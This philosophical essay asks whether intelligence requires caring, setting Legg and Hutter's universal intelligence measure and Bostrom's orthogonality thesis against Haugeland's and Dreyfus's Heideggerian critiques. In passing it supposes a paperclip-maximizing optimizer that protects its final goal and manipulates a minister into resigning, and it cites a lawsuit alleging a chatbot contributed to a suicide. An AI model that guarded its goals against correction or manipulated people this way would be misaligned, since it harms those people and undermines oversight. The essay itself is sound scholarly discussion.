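# Whether intelligence requires caring, and what that would mean for machines that pursue arbitrary goals

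## The question: can something be intelligent if nothing matters to it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. A smaller group of philosophers, most of them readers of Martin Heidegger, think this leaves out the most important part. They argue that a being is intelligent only if it has something at stake in what happens, and that a computer has nothing at stake. The debate goes back to the 1970s. It now has practical importance because much writing about dangerous AI starts by imagining a machine that plans brilliantly but pursues something pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If the philosophers are right, perhaps nobody could build such a machine, or perhaps somebody could and the only mistake would be to call it intelligent. The difference between these two possibilities is important.

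### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most fully worked-out version of the skill idea in *Universal Intelligence*. They took ten definitions of intelligence from psychology and looked for what they had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual deals more or less successfully with an environment it does not fully know, and success implies some goal. They summarize this in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Almost two decades later, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the definitions worth examining.

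To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward lets the agent learn what the goal is without having it built in, which would limit the agent to that one goal, or explained in words, which wouldn't work even with a dog. It indicates only how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent has to find out what raises it, much as a dog learns from a trainer's treats. In their "Two Coins Game", the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. A smarter agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

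The measure itself is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that assigns probabilities to its next action given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1024 and one that takes 11 bits counts for 1/2048. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the measure as the sum of the agent's performance across every computable environment, with simpler ones counting for more. The weighting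 favours agents that try simple explanations first.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general, but the formula still ranks some agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment and is useless nearly everywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher.

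The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because the goal is part of the environment, $\mu$, which determines when the agent receives reward. One environment rewards winning at chess, another rewards making paperclips, and a third rewards destroying them. The formula sums over all of them, so an agent scores well by doing well in whichever it meets. In this report, an optimizer is any system that selects actions by how well it expects them to score on some objective. The formula therefore gives high scores to something close to a *goal-indifferent optimizer*, one whose abilities would serve any objective equally well.

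Legg and Hutter admit that putting the reward outside the agent is artificial. In people the evaluation is internal, as when touching something hot hurts. A more accurate model, they write, would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that evaluates how things are going. They fold the goal system into the environment for convenience, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure performance. But cases like the burnt hand interest the philosophers on the other side because the pain matters to the person who feels it, as well as guiding behaviour as a reward signal does.

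### Any goal at all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the idea that skill and goals are independent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to any given goal. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake; an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means. For somebody who saves money in order to travel, saving is an instrumental goal, and travel is a final goal if it serves nothing further. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. In his deliberately silly examples, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits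 of pi forever, or maximize the number of paperclips.

The words "more or less" allow for a few odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal belongs to an agent only if it connects to the machinery that makes the agent's decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. A highly intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions concerns morality. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), which criticizes how others use the thesis, also reads the qualification as an allowance for paradoxical goals and not as an ethical limit.

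The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom does not claim that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely, or that engineers could easily install any goal they liked. He thinks David Hume's doctrine that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire would support the thesis but isn't required, because it would be enough if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced.

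A calculation shows why the thesis seems natural to people who build planning systems. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Suppose a planner can take one of two actions. Action A has an 80% chance of producing 100 paperclips and otherwise produces nothing. Action B produces 20 paperclips for certain and also has a 50% chance of producing 100 stamps.

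| | Expected paperclips | Expected stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0 |
| Action B | 20 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

The planner picks A, by 80 to 20, if its utility function counts paperclips, and B, by 50 to 0, if it counts stamps. A utility function that values both is no harder to apply. If a paperclip is worth 1 and a stamp is worth $w$, A is worth 80 and B is worth $20 + 50w$, so the planner picks B when $w$ exceeds 1.2. The forecasts and the arithmetic are the same in every case. Only the values assigned to the outcomes change, and the planner's competence doesn't seem to depend on them.

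The example assumes that somebody has already reduced the situation to two actions and a few probabilities. In practice, this reduction is most of the work, and it is the part the philosophers think an uncaring machine would get wrong.

### Having something at stake

John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote about the foundations of AI, took the opposite view in 1979, saying that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) traces the thought to Heidegger, who called the basic character of human life *Sorge*, or care. Care here means being involved in a world where people, projects and things matter to us, rather than feeling affection or kindness. Hubert Dreyfus, the Berkeley philosopher who brought Heidegger into arguments about computers, held that our needs, skills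 and interests make us respond before we represent any facts. Haugeland's own early argument was about language, where some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to be embarrassed or ashamed. More recently, *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies the position to large language models and argues that understanding is impossible without care and the capacity to take responsibility.

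From here on, *caring* means having things matter to oneself, which is what Haugeland called "giving a damn." The term doesn't specify what one cares about or whether the caring is morally good.

Oddly, Legg and Hutter open the chapter that contains their formula with a quotation from Haugeland. He describes the guiding hope of cognitive science, that a theory of natural intelligence will look much like the theories that explain sophisticated computers. He published this two years after his remark about not giving a damn.

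Bring the philosophers' idea to bear on the optimizer and an objection follows:

1. Intelligence requires caring.
2. An optimizer that would serve any goal cares about none.
3. So an optimizer that would serve any goal is not intelligent.

### Two ways of being indifferent

The second line is weaker than it sounds because it relies on an ambiguity in the word "indifferent", which can mean that an agent's abilities would work for any goal, or that nothing matters to the agent. The first doesn't imply the second. A good translator could put a love letter or an eviction notice into French with equal skill and still care a great deal about which one she is given.

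The planner with the paperclips is in a similar position, at least on the surface. Somebody could have made it count stamps. But while it counts paperclips, it isn't neutral between the two, since it passes up 50 expected stamps. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, and each of those agents has a particular final goal. Bostrom even expects most of them to protect the goal they have. So the fact that an agent could have served any goal doesn't show that it cares about none.

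The converse also fails, because a machine can care about nothing without being goal-indifferent. Deep Blue could only play chess, yet few people would suppose that the game mattered to it.

A defender of the objection can repair the second line by dropping the talk of "any goal" and asserting that nothing matters to an optimizer, whatever its utility function. That may well be true, but it is a much bigger claim, and it needs an argument about what separates having a goal from caring about something. Part of the trouble is that caring means different things in the two literatures. Bostrom writes that an agent may "care instrumentally" about its own survival, meaning little more than that survival would help it achieve its goals. Haugeland used "giving a damn" for something much more demanding. A reader who misses this difference will think that one side has refuted the other.

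### Three things the first line could mean

"Intelligence requires caring" could be a claim about the word, namely that we do not, or should not, call anything intelligent unless something matters to it. Ordinary usage and older psychology give this some support. In his 1952 dictionary, James Drever attributed intelligence to any animal or person that is "aware, however dimly," of the relevance of its behaviour to an objective. Legg and Hutter quote the entry and find it close to their own view, but they keep the objective and drop the awareness, which a philosopher could fairly object to.

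Winning this argument achieves very little, because a paperclip machine makes just as many paperclips whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Legg and Hutter point out that a machine with a high score would be powerful and flexible even if one rejects the score as a measure of intelligence. Bostrom treats the word "rational" similarly. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Monday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be superb at planning. Some philosophers will reply that they are describing what intelligence is, not how people use the word. Even if they are right that intelligence requires caring, this limits what the machine can do only if its abilities depend on caring.

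The first line could instead be a claim about ability: a system to which nothing matters will fail at things that intelligent beings manage. This reading is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. Haugeland at least sometimes meant it this way. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on his 1979 paper, records a performance test he proposed for understanding a text, which is whether the text enables the candidate to answer the questions it would enable competent people to answer. In a 2006 interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he also distinguished his view from that of John Searle, who had argued that a program might converse perfectly in Chinese and still understand nothing. Haugeland replied that his own point about the early language programs had been that they did not in fact work.

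Legg and Hutter can treat the ability claim as a fair question. They reply to Searle that understanding interests them only to the extent that it affects measurable performance, and that their score already includes any such effect. They say the same of consciousness and emotion. On this reading, the two camps could share a definition of intelligence and disagree about the facts.

If broad competence requires caring, then any broadly competent machine must care, and nobody could dismiss it as an uncaring optimizer. The objection's defenders may not like this consequence. Faced with such a machine, they would have to accept that things matter to it or give up the claim that broad competence requires caring.

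The last possibility is that an intelligent being can have only certain goals, and that maximizing paperclips is not one of them. Only this reading directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon come close to it without relying on Heidegger. They grant that instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but argue that people also have *general intelligence*, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. Someone brought up to maximize paperclips could think it over and stop. They ask why a machine that outdoes us at everything else would be unable to do the same.

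The claim that intelligence requires caring does not by itself rule out a paperclip maximizer. Rousse, who is on Haugeland's side, insists that caring is morally neutral: drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. And even if every intelligent being must care about something, it does not follow that they must all care about the same thing. Ruling out the maximizer requires a further premise that explains why a drug shipment can matter to someone and a paperclip cannot.

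## Haugeland's first argument: understanding a story takes a reader with something at stake

Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" comes from his 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language", in which he tried to explain why the AI programs of that time handled ordinary English badly. Those programs stored facts as symbols and reasoned from them by explicit rules. Haugeland thought language was a fair test of intelligence in general because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic, as the Lancaster University notes on the paper explain.

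His explanation uses four kinds of *holism*. A holism here is a claim that nobody can understand a piece of language or behaviour by itself, because its meaning depends on some larger whole. The four kinds differ in what that whole is.

### Chess, raincoats and the moon in a well

The least demanding kind is the *holism of intentional interpretation*. According to Lemelin, Haugeland holds that anyone who claims an unfamiliar device plays chess must say what counts as its inputs and outputs, give a reliable scheme for translating them into chess moves, and let a sceptic play against it. The sceptic can't judge the outputs one at a time, because the position on the board depends on every earlier move. For example, a signal may make sense as a certain queen move only if an earlier signal was a certain knight move. We explain people's actions in the same way. A man lying in the middle of the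 road may be exhausted or protesting against heavy lorries, and we decide which by considering what else he seems to believe and want.

According to *common-sense holism*, understanding a sentence can depend on anything an ordinary adult knows. Haugeland's example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be either the raincoat or the bathtub. Most readers never notice the choice, because they know that wet coats drip and that a bathtub is a good place to let them. No dictionary contains this, and nobody can say in advance which piece of common knowledge the next sentence will require. In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland makes the point with a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator will assume a playpen, since boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens. But if "They never found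 the microfilm" comes before it, the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

*Situation holism* concerns texts whose readers have to work out what is going on. In one such story, a man called Khoja looks into a well one evening, sees the moon at the bottom and decides to rescue it with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a hidden rock. Khoja pulls until it suddenly comes loose and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky, "finally back where it belonged", and is proud of the good job he has done.

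The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to infer it, keep Khoja's idea of events separate from the real ones, and see why a fall that had nothing to do with the moon looks to him like success. Facts about wells and hooks help, but only the whole story explains why Khoja thinks the moon is "back". Haugeland adds that mystery writers use this holism deliberately, scattering ambiguous clues that only the full plot can resolve.

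### Embarrassment, guilt and a dead son

Khoja's pride is a small example of *existential holism*, which Haugeland illustrates with three more stories. In one, a dog frightened a white rat that usually followed his friend around campus, and the rat ran so far up inside her trouser leg that she might squash it if she took a step. She had to take down her jeans in public to get it out, which she did "very sheepishly", and passersby applauded. Someone translating this into German has to choose among several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argues that only a translator who appreciates how embarrassing the incident was will choose correctly. And a being can be embarrassed only if it has a sense of itself that matters to it and that an awkward moment can damage.

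In another story, Ralph asks Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful ever got kicked out of heaven. Lucifer suggests a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph keeps praising him. After some hours Ralph gets bored and proposes that they take turns. "That's all I said," Lucifer sighs. The joke is that Lucifer is passing off an enormous betrayal as a minor faux pas. Haugeland thinks we recognize the trick because we have felt guilty about smaller things and wanted to play them down too.

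The last story is one of Aesop's fables. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The father cuts off the snake's tail with an axe, and the snake takes revenge by biting the farm animals. The farmer then brings it sweets and says that they are now even and should forget and be friends. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his dead son and it will never forget its tail. A reader sees that the farmer's offer is hopeless because nothing can make up for the death of a son, even though the offer is sensible as bargaining, since both sides have suffered and both would gain from peace.

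In the earlier examples, the larger whole was a set of rules, a stock of common knowledge or a plot. In these three it includes the reader's own life. Haugeland writes of a being that cares about who it is, as something that endures over time, and concludes that "only such a being can read." The argument fits into four lines:

1. Many texts turn on shame, pride, loyalty or a life going badly.
2. A reader can grasp these only by drawing on a sense of his or her own self and of how it can be hurt.
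3. Computers have no such sense.
4. So computers cannot understand those texts.

Haugeland makes a stronger claim than line 1. He holds that existential holism is essential to understanding any text that has meaning in the familiar sense, with a few exceptions for restricted subjects such as chess, the analysis of mass spectra and airline reservations. He also rejects the plan of teaching computers ordinary English first and literature later, because he thinks everyday conversation is just as full of "life and all its meanings".

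Haugeland is right about a lot of everyday conversation. A listener who takes "He didn't come to the funeral" only as a report of attendance has missed most of its meaning. But the raincoat sentence is everyday English too, and a reader needs to know only about coats and bathtubs to follow it. Most repair manuals and weather forecasts, and nearly all of chemistry, likewise require only knowledge of their subject. Line 1 is safe as a claim about many texts but doubtful as a claim about all of them. This matters for the optimizer, because a machine that understood only the exceptions might still be very good at manufacturing things.

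### Must a reader be able to feel shame?

The argument depends mostly on line 2. A woman who has never been jealous can read *Othello* and follow why a lost handkerchief convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful. She can see that Desdemona makes things worse each time she pleads for Cassio, and she can explain all this to a friend. She may not know what jealousy feels like, but she passes the test of understanding that Haugeland himself proposed, which is whether she can answer the questions a competent reader could answer.

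Haugeland could reply that a reader who has never felt jealousy has still loved people and feared losing them, and can use that to understand jealousy. His own examples also require readers to extend their experience, since no reader has been expelled from heaven or been a snake. So line 2 is most fairly read as claiming that a reader needs something at stake, not that she must have felt the passion in the story.

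This version survives the jealousy case but has another difficulty. If knowledge and inference can take a reader from a petty fib to Lucifer's rebellion, they might also be enough for a reader who began with no feelings, only a great many descriptions of how people behave when they have them. To choose the German word for "sheepishly", it seems enough to know that people mind undressing in public, that the woman had no choice, and that people in her position tend to be bashful. Haugeland's examples show how human readers understand such passages, but not that this is the only way, and he gives no separate argument that it is.

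John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, doubted that the human way of understanding others, by putting oneself in their place, was especially reliable. In notes for his review of Haugeland's later book, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), he remarked that simulating another system is often neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it (*Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"*, 1987). It isn't necessary because general statements are often enough, such as "he will never do X" or "he will try to achieve his goals". One can know that a vain colleague will accept any prize without imagining oneself as him. It isn't sufficient because people who consult their own feelings often misjudge others, particularly those unlike them. Someone who is never embarrassed by nudity might find the rat story puzzling despite having a self.

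Haugeland had another reason for thinking that feelings do something facts cannot. In the last chapter of his 1985 book, he discusses moods, feelings and ego involvement (roughly, the way a person's own standing is at stake in what happens) as possible trouble for cognitivism, the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. He had raised moods in an earlier paper on cognitivism. Being melancholy is different from believing "I am melancholy", because the belief is one among thousands, while the mood colours all of them. If that is right, nobody could give a machine a mood, or an understanding of moods, just by adding to its list of facts.

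McCarthy's *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"* (1977) accepts the observation and proposes a mechanism for it. People often have to decide without all the relevant information, so they list the considerations they can think of and assume the list is complete. McCarthy called this *circumscription*. Someone considering a new job thinks of three advantages and proceeds as though there were no others. The inference is useful but can be wrong, because there may be a fourth. McCarthy proposed that a mood works by changing which facts get onto the list. In a melancholy mood, the person recalls facts they had previously classed as melancholy, and the job looks worse even though their beliefs about it haven't changed.

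This sketch of a mechanism doesn't explain why melancholy is unpleasant or why anything matters to a melancholy person. But line 2 is about what a reader can grasp. A machine that worked as McCarthy suggests would have something that affected its thinking as moods do, and it could use the same mechanism to predict what a melancholy person will overlook. Haugeland would need to say what else understanding a story about melancholy requires.

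### What kind of self?

Line 3 was hardly controversial in 1979. Haugeland wrote that machines "(at present)" lack any personality, so he was not claiming to have proved that no machine could ever have one. From this lack he inferred that nothing can really matter to a machine. That inference does not hold in general. A dog has little or no idea of who it is as an enduring whole, yet being fed and being hurt plainly matter to it, so it cares in this report's sense of the word. Haugeland's reader has to care about what sort of person he or she is, which is harder.

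So a machine might care about something and still not understand the rat story. If paperclips mattered to a paperclip maximizer, it would have a stake in the supply of wire, but that alone would not give it a self that could be embarrassed. If Haugeland is right, it would understand the story no better than a machine that cared about nothing. The self he describes needn't be a good one, though, since Lucifer is proud and would presumably get the joke.

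Haugeland also limits the argument in the 1985 book. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, he says he will not consider whether computers might have "some alien or inhuman kind of intellect". He suspects that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence, and that if we escaped it we would no longer know what we were talking about. McCarthy replied that this gets the subject wrong. He wrote that AI is a branch of computer science concerned with how a machine can achieve goals when its information and computing power are limited, and that whether people think the same way is a question for psychologists. Their disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence". But a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be a very inhuman intellect, and Haugeland had chosen not to consider that kind.

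### Care as an extra part, or as a change in every part

When Haugeland wrote, he could support his argument by pointing to programs that failed. Lemelin, writing in *Continental Philosophy Review* in 2025, accepts that this support is gone. Asked about the raincoat sentence, ChatGPT answered that the coat was wet and explained why the other reading would make the sentence confusing. Lemelin notes that even prominent sceptics now concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of similar pronoun puzzles that researchers had long used to test machines for common sense. Lemelin concludes that these models appear to satisfy everything Haugeland asked for under the headings of intentional interpretation, common sense and situation.

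One response is that the models have three of the four ingredients and need only the last. Lemelin calls this an *additive* view, on which a person and a machine share the same basic abilities to parse sentences, apply background knowledge and follow a plot, and the person also has care. Haugeland's order of presentation encourages this reading, because it makes the four holisms look like a series of benchmarks. But if the machine already handles the stories as well as people do, an additive theorist has to explain what care contributes.

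Lemelin prefers a *transformative* view, on which care changes what all the other abilities are. The distinction comes from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who used it to compare people with other animals. On an additive view of human reason, people perceive the world much as animals do and then reason about what they perceive. Boyle thinks reason changes perception itself, so human and animal perception are different capacities that share a general structure. Lemelin makes the same claim about reading. When a person works out that the raincoat was wet and a language model gives the same answer, Lemelin thinks they are using different abilities rather than one ability by two methods, and that without care the model isn't reading at all.

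To support this, Lemelin draws on Heidegger, who held that care has three inseparable aspects: people always find themselves with a past they did not choose, are absorbed in present business, and understand themselves through what they might become. Lemelin matches the fixed rules of chess with the present, common sense with the inherited past, and the anticipation of a plot with the future. If these three are aspects of care, nobody can have them first and add care afterwards. The match is rather loose. On Haugeland's own account, the sense of a chess move depends on the moves before it, so chess involves the past too, and following Khoja's story takes memory as much as anticipation. More importantly, the fact that the three belong together in people doesn't show that they can't occur separately in something else.

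Lemelin adds a requirement from Haugeland's later work, that anyone who understands must be able to take responsibility for their whole way of making sense of things. This idea grew into Haugeland's account of existential commitment.

### Could any machine pass?

The transformative view protects Haugeland's conclusion from the success of language models, but it may also make that conclusion hard to test. Suppose a model answers every question about the rat, Lucifer and the farmer as well as a thoughtful person would, including new follow-up questions. (Real models have not been perfect at this, although Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite a study in which GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony and non-literal language.) An additive theorist who thought care was necessary for answering well would have to admit a mistake. Lemelin would not, because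 on the transformative view identical answers can come from entirely different capacities. It is then hard to say what a machine could do, or fail to do, that would show whether it understood.

McCarthy wrote that anyone who refuses to call a machine intelligent when it can successfully pretend to be a person has a "non-empirical criterion for intelligence", and he saw no way to continue a scientific discussion with such a person. Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, regards the dispute over whether machines *really* understand as a matter of definitions, although he thinks an ethical question remains.

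These replies are too hasty if they assume that conversation is the only possible test. Fool's gold looks like gold, but chemists can tell them apart by examining what they are made of. Similarly, two readers might give the same answers but differ in a way an investigator could discover by studying how they work. A defender of the transformative view could say that care is such a difference, but would then have to describe what the investigator should look for. Lemelin describes care in terms of a way of being, which gives an engineer with full access to a model's workings very little to check.

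At one point Lemelin does appeal to something observable. He writes that language models are indifferent to what is at stake in a conversation and that this can have terrible consequences, citing a lawsuit by a mother who says a chatbot led her son to kill himself. If indifference shows up as failures to respond properly when someone's life is in danger, then it can be tested. But developers can train a model to respond better, and a model that learned to do so reliably would pass the test. If Lemelin still insisted that the improved model cared no more than the old one did, then the bad responses were not his evidence that the old one was indifferent.

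The move also brings Haugeland close to Searle, whose argument he had rejected. In Lemelin's version, Haugeland can no longer object that the programs don't work, so he has to argue, as Searle did, that working isn't enough for understanding.

Lemelin sees no sign of any limit in principle on what language models can produce, which concedes a lot about what an optimizer could do. An optimizer might therefore be unable to read, in Lemelin's sense, and still go through a minister's letters and work out which one would shame him into resigning.

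## Dreyfus's argument: what is relevant depends on needs and concerns

An optimizer would have to pick out the letter that would shame the minister from thousands that don't matter. Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would fail at this. He came to the subject at MIT in the 1960s, when students from the artificial intelligence laboratory told him they were succeeding where two thousand years of philosophy had failed. He concluded that storing facts was easy compared with knowing which of them matter at the moment, and he thought people can tell which ones matter because they have needs and concerns. Haugeland's argument was about reading, but Dreyfus's applies to anything an optimizer might do, including making paperclips.

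### No fact is relevant in itself

The weight of the pieces makes no difference to someone choosing a chess move, but it may well matter to someone manufacturing chess sets. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, uses this example to argue that facts are relevant only in relation to human purposes. So nobody can mark the relevant facts in advance.

Dreyfus's main example is a bet on a horse race. Usually a bettor needs to consider only the horse's age, its jockey, its past performance and the competition. He grants that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and occasionally something like this decides the race. A programmer could add facts about veterinary medicine and about how people behave when they fight with their employers, but the machine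 would then have to find the relevant ones among everything it had stored.

Labelling the facts by subject doesn't help much. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes, imagines a jockey whose mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a death in the family, but nobody storing that fact would label it "horse-race betting", because it is relevant to countless other things too. If the machine instead looks up everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it will also retrieve irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs. It will never finish if it checks every fact for a possible effect on the race. Ignoring whole classes of facts would shorten the search but sometimes exclude a relevant one.

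The *frame problem* is a version of this difficulty for a changing world. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) describes a computer that stores a representation of the current state of the world. When something changes, the program has to determine which facts it can assume still hold and which it may need to update. If someone moves a lamp, the light on the table changes but the table's weight doesn't. People rarely have to think about this, but a program with a million facts needs some way to avoid checking them all.

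### Frames for choosing frames

Marvin Minsky, who led the MIT laboratory, proposed organizing knowledge into *frames*. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists what is normally relevant there and what to assume by default. Once a program selects the party frame, it can ignore nearly everything that isn't on the list.

Dreyfus objected that the program must first recognize the party, since balloons and a cake could also be in a shop window. To choose the right frame, the program has to know which features of the scene are relevant, but the frame was supposed to supply that knowledge. A second frame for recognizing parties would raise the same problem, as would any further frame.

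Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, illustrates the regress with the word "hot". By one rule it means having a high temperature, and by another it means spicy. A programmer could add a rule that "hot" means spicy in texts about spicy food. But a writer may call a Mexican dish "hot" because it has just come out of the oven, so this rule needs exceptions, which need further rules.

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, attacked earlier versions of this argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he points out that people overlook the jockey's quarrel too, and he accuses Dreyfus of comparing computers with an infallible human being who doesn't exist. Dreyfus answers in *What Computers Can't Do* that human bettors are no more omniscient than machines, but they can recognize that such a fact is relevant if they come across it. A bettor who reads in the newspaper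 that the jockey's mother has died may change her bet at once. This comparison is fair because the person and the machine have the same information.

Papert had a second reply. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of each word depends on its context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would have nowhere to begin. Papert pointed out that by this reasoning nobody could solve

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99,$$

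because we would need to know $y$ before finding $x$, and $x$ before finding $y$. In fact, adding the equations gives $2x = 200$, so $x$ is 100 and $y$ is 1. Programs often work out several unknowns together. Papert also complained that Dreyfus imagined computers searching their memories item by item, as if one had to read the whole telephone directory to find a number. He thought Dreyfus kept declaring things impossible merely because he couldn't think of a way to do them.

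Papert is right that mutual dependence is not a barrier in itself. But the bettor, unlike someone solving the two equations, doesn't know in advance what is relevant. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. He expected programs to overcome it with much more knowledge and much larger machines, while Dreyfus thought that more knowledge would make the search harder. Today's language models provide evidence on this disagreement.

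The regress also proves less than Dreyfus wanted. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever apply one. So at some point a person or a machine has to respond to a situation without consulting a rule. A bodily need, a habit, or connections that training has strengthened in an artificial network could make this possible. Dreyfus therefore needs a separate argument that concern makes it possible in people and that nothing else could make it possible in a machine.

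### How a situation draws a response

Dreyfus takes the argument about people from Heidegger's account of equipment. A carpenter who is hammering well pays attention to the nail and the shelf she is building, not to the hammer. Heidegger called things *ready-to-hand* when we use them in this way, and *present-at-hand* when we step back and see them as objects with properties. Adding "used for hammering" to a list of the hammer's properties does not capture readiness-to-hand, because it leaves out the nails, the shelf and the carpenter's skill. Heidegger warned that functions or values attached to objects in this way are only more facts. A machine would then have to work out when those facts were relevant.

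Dreyfus uses the word *solicitation* for the way a situation, as a person experiences it, draws them into action. A person leaving a familiar room usually just goes out the door, without first noticing it and inferring that it would be a good way out. Taylor gives the example of a man who has fallen among thugs. Being afraid for his life already means seeing the bulge in someone's pocket as a threat. He doesn't first see the bulge and then work out that it is dangerous. Taylor concludes that we needn't explain how a concern selects the relevant facts, because having the concern is the same thing as being aware of the situation in that light.

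Experience makes these responses more precise. Someone who has lived in a city for years sees the way home where a newcomer sees a confusing set of streets. What we learn changes how things look to us, and how they look changes what we do next. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty called this loop the *intentional arc*. Dreyfus thinks we are also constantly drawn towards a better grip on our situation, without needing to know beforehand what the best grip would be. He compares this to a radio beacon that is silent while a plane is on course and gives a stronger signal the further the plane strays.

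Dreyfus's classroom example shows how this account is meant to deal with the frame problem. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. If she writes "open windows" on the board, she doesn't check whether the windows have moved. She has learned from experience which changes matter, and she assumes everything else has stayed as it was.

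Experience and need play different roles in this example. The teacher knows from years around writing and windows that writing doesn't move windows. A machine might learn this without ever feeling warm. Her need for a comfortable temperature explains why the heat gives her a reason to act. Dreyfus treats experience and need as inseparable, and perhaps they are in people, but the example does not show that this learning depends on discomfort.

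Dreyfus admits that the frame problem returns when the context changes and something outside the present task becomes important. Merleau-Ponty suggested that other familiar situations are always at the edge of our attention and that we already feel drawn towards them, much as someone facing the front of a house feels drawn to go around and see the back. This describes what noticing is like but doesn't explain how anyone does it. Dreyfus looked to work on robots and brains for an explanation.

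### Why Brooks and Agre did not solve it

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots that kept no internal map of their surroundings. They relied on current sensor readings instead, so they had no map that could go out of date when something moved. Brooks thought this was why his robots could handle the frame problem.

Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance but thought it avoided the problem. The robots responded only to the few fixed features their sensors could detect, much as ants do. Brooks had decided in advance what could be relevant and had put off the question of learning. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then tried to build Cog, a humanoid robot meant to talk and handle objects. Dreyfus writes that it achieved none of its goals, and he cites his brother's point that an early success of this kind need not be progress towards the final goal.

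Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, drew on Heidegger more directly. Their program Pengi played a video game called Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented the role a block could play, such as being close enough to kick, and treated any block in that role the same way instead of tracking each one as a separate object. Dreyfus conceded that Agre had understood Heidegger's idea of the ready-to-hand better than he had himself. Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of things, namely tools, whereas Agre saw that it concerned what something is for in the present activity.

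But when a block came close, a rule determined Pengi's response. The program learned nothing, and its designers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game. A human player might notice mid-game that the joystick was sticking and adjust to it, but nothing new could become relevant to Pengi in this way.

### What Freeman's rabbits were meant to add

The neuroscientist Walter Freeman studied the brains of alert, moving rabbits and developed a model of how they learn. In this model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. The better the food satisfies the rabbit's need, the more the connections strengthen between neurons in its olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that handles smell. Freeman found that every neuron in the bulb contributes to perceiving each smell, so no small group of cells is responsible for detecting, say, carrots.

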